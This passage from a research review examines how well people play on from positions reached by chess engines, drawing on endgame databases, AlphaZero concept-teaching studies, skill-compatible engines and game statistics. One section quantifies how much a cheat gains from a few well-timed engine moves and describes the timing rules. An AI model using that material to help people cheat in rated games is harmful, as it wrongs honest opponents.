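In the 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, built a database of about 4 million entries for the ending of queen against rook. The side with the queen wins from nearly every position, and masters could normally count on beating any human defender. At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters (the title below grandmaster) played the queen's side against the database. They were Hans Berliner, a former world champion at correspondence chess, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. Neither had ever faced a perfect defence in this standard ending. Neither could win, despite many attempts, according to an account by the British AI researcher Donald Michie quoted in van Emden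 and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window*.

In 1978, the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win the rook or give checkmate against Thompson's chess program Belle. He had fifty moves, because under tournament rules a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. He failed. According to the newspaper column *Mark Rubery Chess*, he came better prepared to a rematch and won the rook on the fiftieth move. Preparation seems to have helped, but a single game won with no moves to spare is weak evidence.

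Rubery also describes a position that shows why the ending is so hard. A database lists the position as a win for the queen, but the attacker must find a queen move that looks wrong, while the defender only has to move the rook back and forth along one row, which is easy to remember.

*Reference Fallible Endgame Play* (2003) uses Browne's games to show how a player's moves reveal their skill. It compares the player with a range of imaginary players, from one who moves at random to one who plays perfectly, each more likely than the last to choose good moves. The same model can estimate how hard a position is for a player of a given level, which the database alone cannot do.

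### Roycroft against the database

People had long understood the ending Browne played, at least well enough to beat one another. But for two bishops against a knight, experts had written that the knight's side could draw with a defensive setup named after the nineteenth-century analysts Kling and Horwitz. In 1983 Thompson's database showed that the bishops win even against this setup. Because experts had believed this defense held, players had no established winning method to learn.

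John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, set out to learn the ending. He edited *EG*, the quarterly magazine that had first published Thompson's result. He worked with the database at length and tried to understand a published sample win by dividing it into five phases.

Michie and Hayes-Michie report that a later test showed he had mastered at least part of the ending, but not all of it. He had also learned enough for *EG* to publish detailed descriptions of how to win it.

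A perfect player wins every position the database lists as a win, so any of these that Roycroft failed to win counts as takeover loss. One man's results can't show how other experts would do, but few people can have been better prepared, so most players would probably have done worse.

### The human window

Michie used the term *human window* for what separates endings people can master from those they cannot. Van Emden and Vellino explain it by comparing different ways to write a program that plays queen against rook perfectly.

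One program could look up each position in the complete table. A person could do the same with a printed copy, but nobody could memorise its 4 million entries, and each entry gives a move without any reason for it. At the other extreme, a program could contain only the rules of chess and search every continuation to the end. Anyone can understand how that program works, but nobody could do the search in their head, because human short-term memory can hold only a few moves and replies.

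Programs that use more general knowledge fall between these extremes. Some have rules that match a type of position to a move. Others break the ending into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and search only to the end of the current stage. These programs need much less memory than the table and much less calculation than the full search. The human window is the range where a person can both understand the method and use it, because the knowledge is compact enough to remember and the calculation is shallow enough to do.

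On this view, the ending of two bishops against a knight is partly outside the window, at least for Roycroft. We can't tell from his results whether the ending has no simple method or he just hadn't found it. A better description of its phases might make the whole ending learnable.

Michie's concern went beyond chess. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a rolling mill and kept the operators on to override it if something went wrong. The operators could not understand what the mill was doing. At first they were tempted to step in when the computer was working well. Later they learned to leave it alone, but then failed to step in when they were needed. Michie argued that people can't supervise a program effectively if its designers cared only about performance. The case is an anecdote, but it shows how a person who could run the mill might still take over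 at the wrong time.

Michie and Hayes-Michie next turned to queen against two bishops, which they thought was even harder for people. Roycroft wrote to thirteen grandmasters on the project's behalf, enclosing a 71-move win from Thompson's database, and asked them to divide it into phases or describe any other patterns they saw. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had apparently awed the grandmasters. It may have, but some may not have replied because they were busy and the questionnaire was long and unpaid.

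If experts couldn't supply the missing concepts, perhaps a program could find them in the database and teach them to people. By the end of 1988 the project had only begun to try this, and was still far from explaining a 71-move win. One of its programs, CIGOL, was given two positions in which the kings stood illegally close together, and inferred that both involved neighbouring rows. The user then named the new concept "adjacent".

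More recent evidence suggests that a strong chess network's knowledge may be hard to put into human terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers may still use these concepts in a form that the researchers' method misses. But if they mostly don't use them, it may be impossible to explain the network's moves in terms that players know.

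### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, came much closer to what Michie and Hayes-Michie had hoped to do. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed new to people and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

The researchers started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such positions are likely to involve knowledge that AlphaZero gained late in its training. In each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with lines it had rejected. Let $z_t$ be the list of numbers that represents the position inside the network after $t$ moves. The researchers looked for a list of weights $v$ that gives a higher total, $v \cdot z_t$, along the chosen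 line than along the rejected ones. Of the lists that did so, they took the one with the smallest weights overall, which leaves out most of the network's numbers. This list is the concept, and it has no name or description. A computer can find examples of it by searching for other positions where the same weights separate the chosen line from the rejected ones.

Most of these concepts were of no use for teaching. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of a concept's examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because positions from human games could represent those concepts about as well as positions from AlphaZero's own games, or better.

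The four grandmasters included current and former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three stages. They first tried to find the best move in each puzzle. Then they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

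| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, since eight rises and two falls imply a figure of at least 0.3 across the thirteen concepts. If rises and falls were equally likely, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to two about 11% of the time. The results are encouraging, but they could be partly luck.

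The study also had no control group. All four grandmasters saw AlphaZero's solutions, so we don't know how much they would have improved without them. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random. The grandmasters may also have noticed that the natural move was usually wrong and started looking for strange ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think that players at this level are less susceptible to it because they look for unusual ideas anyway. They did run a control with the weaker network, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but there is no such evidence that the particular concepts mattered for the human players.

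### What the grandmasters missed

The puzzles give a good idea of what it would be like to inherit one of AlphaZero's positions. In one, White has a strong attack against a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's first row and begins to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes a long time and eases the pressure on the enemy king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. A player who took over after the queen's retreat might well resume the attack and lose the advantage.

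Another puzzle comes from the opening. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves it further forward, where a pawn advances to attack it, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. Someone who took over just after the bishop's retreat would see a fairly ordinary position, with no sign that its strength depended on a queen sacrifice three moves later.

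The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and two afterwards. The concept combines two familiar ideas, provoking weaknesses and sacrificing the queen, but players rarely combine them in this way or for such a long-term purpose. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas belong in which kinds of position, while AlphaZero, which never studied human games, is freer to use them elsewhere.

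Schut and colleagues also note that AlphaZero's training rewards optimal play, while people can exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. A person who takes over a level position may therefore have practical winning chances that the engine was not trained to create.

### Training for a machine's positions

The grandmasters only had to choose a move, not play the position out, whereas winning an ending against a database takes a long run of good moves. A position that required several moves of that difficulty in a row would presumably have been harder for them, though the later moves might be easier once they had understood the first.

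Both kinds of training were also narrow. Roycroft studied a single ending, and little of what he learned would help with queen against two bishops. The grandmasters learned from only a few examples and then faced new positions, which is closer to what a takeover requires. But the researchers had chosen those positions to fit the concepts they had just taught. In a real game, a player would also have to recognise which idea applied, and it might be one that nobody had taught them. The researchers had also discarded the concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples, which probably made the results look better.

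A better experiment would combine the two methods. Some players would study a machine's positions while others spent the same time on ordinary training, and everyone would then play out new positions against the same opponent. Schut and colleagues propose changing the training to let players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. The players would then learn why their natural move fails, as well as which move is better. Roycroft could do this with the database, whose replies were always perfect, but he did not master the whole ending.

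## Simulations: human-like programs that share a game with a superhuman engine

AlphaZero and the endgame databases pick their moves without regard to who will take over, so a person who inherits one of their positions has to do all the adapting. An engine could help by steering towards positions that a weaker player can handle. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* proposes testing such an engine by letting a much weaker player replace it at any point in the game and seeing whether that player still does well. The researchers ran the test entirely with programs, using human-like models in place of people.

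### Two ways to share a game

In the test, two teams play each other, each with a strong and a weak partner. In one version, a coin flip before each move decides which partner makes it, so the strong partner may not get to finish an attack it begins. If the attack needs three more exact moves, the chance that the strong partner will make all three itself is one in eight.

Takeovers in this game are very short. Once the weak partner gets the move, it plays for two turns on average, and the chance that it gets all of the next ten turns is less than one in a thousand. The club players in the 600 games, by contrast, had to finish alone. In terms of the earlier theory, the coin-flip game is the case where the machine takes each turn with probability ½. If the player in the worked example shared moves with an engine in this way, the demanding move A would be worth about 0.48 and the safer move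 B about 0.57. The engine should therefore choose B, even though it expects to make half of the follow-up moves itself.

The other version is hand-and-brain chess, in which the strong partner always names the piece and the weak partner chooses where to move it. The weak partner therefore has to complete a partly made decision rather than take over a position. Suppose the best move on the board is a knight move worth 0.70, but the weak partner would find it only 30% of the time and would otherwise make a knight move worth 0.40. Naming the knight is then worth 0.49. If the best rook move is worth only 0.60, but the weak partner would find it 90% of the time and the other rook moves are worth 0.50, naming the rook is worth 0.59. A strong partner that names the piece in its own favourite move would choose the knight, even though the rook is better here.

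### Three designs for a weak partner

The researchers built three programs that, unlike an ordinary engine, don't assume that a player of their own strength will make every later move.

One of them has the engine search over human-like moves, so the continuations it examines include the mistakes a weak partner might make.

Another program looks only two moves ahead, using a model of its partner. For each possible move, it considers how the other team might reply and what its own team might play next, and it favors moves that lead to good results on average. This should catch a blunder that the partner would make immediately. The search doesn't reach a problem that arises five moves later, so the program can still lead its partner into a position that gradually gets worse.

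The researchers made the remaining program by further training a strong network on games between mixed teams, so that its estimates came to reflect the results such teams get. In principle, the network can learn about difficulties too distant for a two-move look-ahead to detect, but what it learns depends on the partners it trained with.

### Weaker alone, stronger in a team

The new programs are weaker than Leela in ordinary chess, but they beat it as team leaders. The difference is largest for the program that looks two moves ahead. Playing alone against Leela, it scored 14%, which puts it about 315 points below Leela under the Elo formula. When each had a weak partner, its team scored 66.5% against Leela's team, an advantage of about 120 Elo points.

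The look-ahead program gained its advantage because its weak partner lost less through mistakes than Leela's did. The look-ahead program's partner lost an average of 3.37 percentage points of winning chances per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21, about a quarter more. If each partner made 20 moves in a game, the difference would add up to about 17 percentage points, though the look-ahead program's own weaker moves would offset some of that. The weak partners were equally skilled, so the difference must come mainly from the positions they had to play, as the theory suggests.

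### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

The gap between 3.37 and 4.21 has two possible causes. The look-ahead program may have made things easier for its own partner, or harder for Leela's. For example, if the other team's weak player is about to move, leaving that player with one safe reply and six losing ones is an excellent choice, but it does nothing to help the program's own partner.

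To separate the two effects, the researchers tested one version of the program that tried only to trick the opposing weak player and another that tried only to help its own weak player.

| Version of the look-ahead program | Team score against Leela's team |
|---|---|
| Help and trick | 66.5% |
| Trick only | 62.5% |
| Help only | 57% |

Tricking accounts for most of the advantage. Help alone raised the score 7 points above even, and adding help to a program that already set traps raised it by 4. Help therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the total 16.5-point advantage, depending on whether one counts help or tricking first.

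The team score therefore overstates how much the program helped its partner. Traps help someone taking over a position only if the opponent is weak enough to fall into them. A club player who takes over against another club player would benefit from both effects. Against a grandmaster, most of the traps would fail, and the 57% would be the better guide. Even that figure may be somewhat too high, because a move chosen to simplify the game for one weak player can still happen to confuse the other.

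### Partners of a different kind

A general model of weak players averages over many people, so the researchers also used models of 23 individual players as weak partners. The median team score was 53.3%, a real but small advantage equivalent to about 23 rating points.

Models of individual players also need a lot of data. According to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), the earlier kind of individual model predicted a player's moves less well than the general Maia did when it had only 1,000 of that player's games, and it needed about 5,000 to do better. Few people have that many recorded games. A newer method can start adapting to a player from 20 games, so a personalised chess partner is more practical now than when the researchers ran their test.

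The advantage disappeared when the weak partner played in a different style from the one the strong program was built for. The team then scored only 44%, so an ordinary Leela was the better partner. The strong program had learned to work with a particular pattern of mistakes, which didn't help a partner who was about as weak but made different ones. A person who takes over has their own habits, and an engine that misjudges those habits may do worse than one that ignores them.

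### A few engine moves at the right moment

Although an engine's moves can be very unsuitable for a weak partner, cheats gain a lot by borrowing them. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* measures this gain in simulation. White could receive a limited number of moves from Stockfish at its maximum rating setting of 3190, and made the rest alone. With no help, White averaged about 0.51 points a game. One well-timed engine move raised this to 0.71, and four raised it to 0.91. By the Elo formula, one move was worth about 140 rating points and four were worth nearly 390.

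Timing accounts for almost all of this. The table compares three ways of choosing when to help. Each score is an average over a million games.

| Engine moves allowed | Random moments | Fixed thresholds | Waiting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

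With fixed thresholds, the helper samples ten moves that the weak player might make and ten of its own, and compares their average evaluations. It steps in if its own moves are better by a set amount, such as 0.205 when it has one move to give. When it has several, the threshold starts lower and rises as they run out. The waiting rule also takes later opportunities into account, so the helper is less likely to use its only move on a moderate mistake just before a disastrous one. The timing could still be improved, since the score with one move rose from 0.705 to 0.743 when the helper could see how the game would end and choose between the moment it had picked and the next opportunity.

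A single engine move at a random moment had no measurable benefit. The score was 0.512, compared with 0.515 without help. A small difference between the sets of games is a more likely explanation for this drop than takeover loss cancelling out the benefit of a better move, because a second engine move at a random moment added 0.021. Five engine moves at random moments helped less than one at a well-chosen moment.

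### Who the simulated cheats were

Both players in these games were Stockfish with its rating limited to 1500. At reduced strength, Stockfish considers several moves and randomly favours some of the weaker ones. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group that develops Maia, found that weakened versions of Stockfish match human moves only 35 to 40% of the time and play like the normal engine with random errors added. After the superhuman engine makes a move, weakened Stockfish will often continue with the right plan because its search still finds it, while a person with the same rating may never find it.

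Human games suggest that people make less of an advantage than the weakened Stockfish does. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* compares the weakened Stockfish with Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520, starting from positions with the same estimated advantage. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the weakened Stockfish scored 0.81 and the people 0.64. At move 15, the corresponding scores were 0.67 and 0.58. Across all the positions compared, people scored about 0.08 less. Subtracting this from the result for one well-timed move gives about 0.63 for a human cheat, which is still far better than 0.51.

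That correction is rough. The gap varied from 0.02 in nearly level positions to 0.17 in the most favourable ones, and a well-chosen engine move tends to produce favourable positions, so 0.08 may be too small. The timing rules also come from watching a weakened Stockfish make random errors. People's errors differ from these in kind and timing, so a helper tuned to people might time its help better.

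### Useful help that isn't the best help

The cheating results are consistent with Narayanan and colleagues' experiment, in which club players often did better after a move other than the engine's top move. The two studies compare the engine's move with different alternatives. For a cheat, the alternative is the move they would have played unaided, which is often a serious mistake if the moment is well chosen. The club players' results also allow a comparison between the engine's move and the move that suited them best.

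Both findings can hold at once, as in this example with invented numbers. A player is about to overlook a threat, and the position is worth 0.30 to them if they move unaided. The engine's top move answers the threat with a sharp counterattack, which is worth 0.55 if the player then has to continue alone. A plain defensive move would be worth 0.62. The engine's move gains the player 0.25, which is a very large gain for one move, but it is still 0.07 worse than the defensive move.

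The two moves may well be the same in many of the best moments for cheating, because a helper that waits for large gains will often pick positions where one move is far better than the rest. The engine's advice is most likely to be unsuitable in quieter positions, where several moves are about equally good for an engine but some are much harder to follow up.

### Handovers between language models

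Researchers have since applied the coin-flip idea to language models. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger model on arithmetic word problems while a weaker one took over at random during each solution. The stronger model earned a reward only if the shared solution reached the right answer. Before this training, 99% of its answers used a special notation unfamiliar to the weaker model, but it stopped using the notation within 20 training updates. Its accuracy stayed above the weaker model's.

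Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tried the method on competition mathematics, where a weaker model took over every other step of the reasoning. A problem counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. When sharing the work, a model trained with a weak partner kept 99.8% of its solo score, compared with 94.3% for a model with ordinary training. The two models did about equally well alone, so, unlike in chess, learning to work with a weaker partner barely reduced the model's solo performance.

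Jiao and colleagues warn that success in such a test does not prove that the weaker model understood the stronger one's reasoning. The stronger model may have corrected its partner's errors, or the partner may have solved its part independently. The same caution applies to the coin-flip game, because a weak partner who makes two harmless moves before the engine returns may not know what the position requires.

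### What simulated partners leave out

The weak partner in a simulation is a program, so a strong program can predict it far better than it could predict a person. *Chessformer* reports tests in which the original Maia matched 51.6% of human moves and Maia-3 did only 5.5 percentage points better. Those tests also left out time trouble, when a takeover is probably most dangerous.

Human-like models can also play more consistently than the people they copy. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing the Maia trained on 1100-rated players to playing a committee of those players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. That version has had a Lichess rating of 1582 in slow games. Part of the gap between 1100 and 1582 may come from the separate rating scales for fast and slow games, but a partner like this will probably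 blunder less often than a real 1100-rated player.

A subtler problem is that some of these models don't take earlier moves into account. *Chessformer* lists the original Maia and Maia-2 as using only the current position, and the network that Narayanan and colleagues used to simulate club players had no record of earlier moves either. A person who has been playing has a plan, remembers which ideas they have already rejected, and may be thrown when a partner's move makes no sense to them. For these models, every position is like one they have just taken over, so comparing their play before and after a handover can't measure how much the interruption would harm a person's play.

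The simulated partners also don't lose confidence after a bad move or learn over several games what their partner is trying to do. These effects work in opposite directions, so it's unclear whether a real person would benefit more or less from a helpful engine than Maia did. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* includes no games with people that could settle this. The closest test is the experiment with club players, where the results for the weakest and strongest players differed from the simulated ones.

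## Game records: engine evaluations, complex positions and head starts

Human-like programs only approximate human play, but there are millions of recorded games between real people. In many of them, one player reaches a position that an engine judges to be better for that player, and has to play on without the engine's help. The results show how much such an advantage is worth to players of different strengths. But people mostly reached these positions by their own choices, so the results probably understate how hard it is to continue from a position an engine reached.

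### The same evaluation, different scores

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who develops statistical tests for cheating in chess, has compared engine evaluations with human results for many years. In Regan's *Magnus and the Turkey Grinder* (2016), the data are more than 100,000 positions from tournament games between players rated about 2000. The average score follows this curve almost exactly:

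$$f(x) = A + \frac{1 - 2A}{1 + e^{-Bx}}$$

Here $x$ is Stockfish's evaluation in pawns, $B$ sets how steeply the score rises with $x$, and $A$ is the share of points that players fail to score from completely winning positions. For this group, $B$ is about 0.89 and $A$ about 0.025. A player who is one pawn ahead therefore scores about 70%, and a player with an overwhelming advantage scores about 97.5%.

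A rating advantage of 150 points also gives an expected score of about 70%, so for these players an extra pawn is worth about 150 rating points. Regan's *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018) emphasizes that this holds only for ratings near 2000. The curve gets steeper as ratings rise, and stronger players throw away fewer won games. An extra pawn could nearly decide a game for Magnus Carlsen while making little difference to a beginner. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because Regan's *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) described the curve as only a little flatter for lower-rated players.

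Two formulas for modern games suggest a larger difference. Lichess converts evaluations into expected scores with a curve fitted to online games by players rated 2300 on the site. The blogger jk_182, in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, fitted a curve of the same type to about 4,500 slow games, counting only evenly matched players around grandmaster level. The two curves give these scores:

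| Stockfish's evaluation | Lichess players rated 2300 | Grandmasters in slow games |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 55% | 59% |
| +1.0 | 59% | 68% |
| +2.0 | 68% | 82% |
| +3.0 | 75% | 91% |

The last grandmaster figure is somewhat too high, because the curve overestimates real scores from +3 upwards. The grandmasters also had more time to think. Some of the gap may come from the engine, since Stockfish's scale has changed and a version from around 2022 could show +2.0 where an older one had shown +1.0. Because of this change in scale, the 68% for grandmasters doesn't contradict Regan's 70% for much weaker players.

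A second post by the same blogger, *How Opening Advantages Translate into Results in Online Games*, avoids most of these problems by comparing different ratings at the same time limits. It uses 3,000 games for each combination of rating and time limit, and takes the evaluation at move 10. In one-minute games, players rated 1200 scored only about 60% from +6, an advantage worth roughly two knights. Players rated 2400 scored 85 to 90% with the largest advantages, even without extra time for each move. Stockfish would win almost every game from +6 against a 1200-rated opponent, so the weaker group's takeover loss was about 0.4. Many of those players must have run out of time, but a person who takes over in a one-minute game also risks this.

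### Playing on when ahead

People also play less accurately when they have an advantage. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, examined 726,120 positions from 10,317 tournament games and found that the average error grew steadily as the position became more one-sided. For engines that were ahead, it hardly grew. In Regan's *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), grandmasters rated about 2600 lost an average of 0.06 pawns per move in level positions and 0.12 when they were three-quarters of a pawn ahead.

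The grandmasters' errors were twice as large at +0.75 as at zero, and the shape of the score curve is not enough to explain this. The curve is steepest at zero, so an error loses fewer points when a player is already ahead, and some loss of accuracy there could be sensible. But at +0.75, a small error loses a grandmaster only about 8% fewer points than it does at zero.

Regan and colleagues also tested the explanation using games between players of different ratings, and found that players were most accurate in level positions whoever they faced. Players who took risks rationally would be most careful at a different evaluation against an opponent rated 150 points lower, because the steepest part of the score curve moves by about a pawn. The researchers suggest that people judge the difference between two moves relative to the size of the advantage, much as a shopper cares less about saving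 five dollars on a car than on a shirt. One-sided positions may also be harder to play, which would produce the same pattern without any error of judgement.

In the same records, people scored 2 to 3 percentage points less at any given evaluation when it was their turn than when it was their opponent's. Engines showed no such effect. Regan and colleagues think this is because the player on move has the first chance to blunder. Someone who takes over on their own turn therefore starts at a slight disadvantage.

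### How hard an engine's line is to follow

An evaluation rests on a *principal variation*, the sequence of best moves that the engine expects from both sides. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, measures how hard that sequence is to find. The starting point is the gap $\Delta$ between the engine's evaluations of the best and second-best moves. The chance that a player picks the best move is

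$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}$$

where $\Delta_0$ represents the player's skill. Barthelemy sets it at 1 pawn for beginners, 0.5 for intermediate players and 0.1 for experts. If the best move is half a pawn better than the alternative, a beginner finds it 62% of the time and an expert more than 99%. If the two moves are equally good, everyone has a 50% chance.

Multiplying these chances along the line gives the probability of finding all of it. The *variation entropy* is that probability expressed in bits:

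$$S = -\log_2 (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)$$

Barthelemy uses eight half-moves, four by each side, because a player must also foresee the opponent's replies. The entropy runs from 0 bits, when every move is obvious, to 8, when every choice is a coin flip. If the gap is half a pawn at every step, the entropy is about 5.5 bits for a beginner, 3.6 for an intermediate player and less than 0.1 for an expert. Barthelemy treats 4 bits, a one-in-sixteen chance of finding the whole line, as roughly the limit of what people can manage.

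The measurements cover about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. With the beginner setting, average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game. With the expert setting, it started near 4 bits and soon fell lower. Experts had the most trouble in nearly level positions, and about 64% of positions were within a pawn of equality. Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people, because most players could not find the moves that justify them. No beginners took part, so the beginner figures only predict what beginners would face if they took over a top player's game.

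Some evidence suggests that the gap between moves affects real players. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) found that players rated 2000 or more generally thought longer in fast games when the gap was smaller, and longest when it was around 0.1 pawns. The exceptions included opening positions, where players often chose quickly between nearly equal moves because they had memorised the theory.

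But a player may lose little by missing a line that is hard to find. In Barthelemy's model, a player who misses the best move plays the second-best and loses the difference in evaluation between them. A beginner facing a gap of 0.1 pawns chooses wrongly almost half the time but loses only about 0.05 pawns on average. With a gap of 1.28 pawns, the beginner usually chooses correctly but loses about 0.28 pawns on average, the highest average loss for any gap. Eight choices with the 0.1-pawn gap have an entropy of 7.4 bits, far above the limit, while eight with the 1.28-pawn gap have only 2.8 bits, even though the beginner loses more than five times as much on them on average.

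High entropy therefore means that a person will probably leave the engine's line, but not that doing so will worsen their position. The measure also leaves out third-best and worse moves, which a beginner will often play.

Park also notes that measures like this one don't show which side has the harder task. In Park's Lichess games, the tilt of level positions towards one side carried over between separate groups of accounts by 0.69 on a scale from 0 (no carry-over) to 1 (full carry-over), and by 0.94 in the most popular positions. A player deciding whether to take over would want to know which side has the harder task, and so far only large collections of games can show that.

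### Strategic tension

People may also struggle with an engine's position because too much in it is unresolved. Chess players say a position has *tension* when pieces could capture one another but neither side has done so yet. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) measures tension by treating each position as a network.

The points of the network are pieces and empty squares, joined by three kinds of link. An attack link joins a piece to an enemy piece it can capture. A defence link joins a piece to a friendly piece under attack if it could recapture on that square. A control link joins a piece to an empty square where it could capture an enemy piece that moved in. Strategic tension, $\lambda_1$, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix recording these links.

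For long routes through the network, each extra step multiplies the number of possible routes by about $\lambda_1$. If every point had the same number of links, $\lambda_1$ would equal that number. In a position with high tension, a change in one place can affect many others, so a small mistake may have large consequences. However, Cerioli and colleagues measured tension only as a property of positions and did not test whether people make more mistakes when it is high.

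One study compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 games between Stockfish and Leela. In both groups, tension rose until about move 15, stayed high until about move 30 and then fell. Tension peaked higher in the human games but also fell faster. People captured on 20.2% of their moves, compared with 13.0% for the engines, so they had fewer pieces left later in the game. The higher peak is less well established than the faster decline, because an appendix describes the human peak in the middle of the game as lower than the engines'.

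Total tension over the first 75 moves by each side also rose with rating. Among Lichess players rated 1000 to 2700, the relationship was almost a straight line. Grandmasters had more than weaker players, especially in slow games, and Stockfish's total tended to rise as it searched further ahead. (A related measure exists for Go.)

Games of random moves had the highest tension, so high tension alone is not a sign of skill. Random players leave captures on the board because they have no plan. When Stockfish searches only one half-move ahead, it takes what it can, and tension drops sharply. Tension rises again as the engine gets stronger, presumably because a strong player can leave a threat unresolved and still keep track of it.

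This suggests that the timing of a takeover matters. A person who replaces an engine at move 35 will typically face more pieces and more unresolved threats than people are used to at that stage. A grandmaster should find this less strange than a club player would. Exchanging pieces would lower the tension but might give up some of the advantage.

### Do preset openings explain the difference?

The engine games came from the Top Chess Engine Championship, where the organisers prescribe opening moves. These openings often give one side an advantage, because strong engines would otherwise draw too many games. In a reply to a reader of *When Data Serves Turkey*, Regan put White's usual advantage after the opening at about 0.3 pawns, but sometimes saw twice that after the championship's prescribed moves. In Cerioli and colleagues' data, too, evaluations moved away from zero almost immediately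 in the engine games, but they stayed close to it throughout the human openings.

The two groups therefore played different kinds of position from the start, which makes the early part of the comparison unreliable. An opening chosen to produce a fight could raise the tension in the engines' games, and one that gives White a lasting space advantage could keep pieces on the board.

The researchers' other simulations help to separate these effects. They had Stockfish play itself from positions reached after each side's first six moves in games between top human players. Its total tension still tended to rise with search depth. When they limited it to roughly human strength, it still maintained more tension than people with similar ratings. The matching was rough because search depth converts poorly into a human rating, but preset openings cannot explain this result.

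Six moves is still much less than a grandmaster prepares. A fairer test would have engines play on from the positions that grandmasters reached at move 20. If tension then fell more slowly than in the original games, the openings could not be the cause.

### When preparation runs out

A grandmaster who has memorised an engine's moves takes over when the opponent leaves the prepared line. Cerioli and colleagues see signs of this in their data. Human players typically follow known theory until about move 20, which is also when tension tends to peak. The peak is higher among higher-rated players, whereas Stockfish's gets slightly lower as it searches deeper. The researchers infer that strong players use memorised moves to reach very complex positions, then simplify once they have to think for themselves.

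The evaluations are consistent with this. In the human games, they stayed near zero through the opening. Between about moves 15 and 20, the evaluations of games that ended in a win began to diverge from those of draws. Serious mistakes may start when the memorised moves end, but the study did not record where each player's preparation stopped, and the middlegame would probably bring more mistakes anyway. Clock times could help settle this, since a sudden change from instant replies to long thinks often marks the end of preparation.

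Of the human players who were at least a pawn ahead at about move 20, about 71% went on to win, compared with 59% of the engines. The humans won more often because their human opponents defended less well, not because they played better than the engines. If Stockfish would have won all of the humans' games against the same opponents, the human players' takeover loss was between about 0.15 and 0.29, depending on how many of the games they didn't win were draws.

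Most preparation aims for an advantage of less than a full pawn. On the grandmaster curve, an advantage of 0.3 pawns gives an expected score of about 56%, only six percentage points more than in an even game. Having to move in an unfamiliar position could remove nearly half of that gain, if Regan and colleagues' figure of 2 to 3 percentage points applies there.

Like Praggnanandhaa, the elite grandmaster Shakhriyar Mamedyarov has accepted a worse evaluation to end his opponent's preparation early. At the 2022 Tata Steel tournament, he advanced the pawn in front of his king's knight two squares on the third move. Engines rate the move poorly, according to the Lichess bloggers experience and spirit, but another grandmaster later repeated it. A player who surprises an opponent this way may also have studied the positions that follow. Preparation can also fail because it is wrong, as when Péter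 Leko refuted Vladimir Kramnik's computer-checked line in their 2004 world championship match.

### Head starts against an engine

In an *odds game*, the stronger player starts without one or more of their pieces. The weaker player has an advantage that anyone can understand, and has to hold it against a far better opponent.

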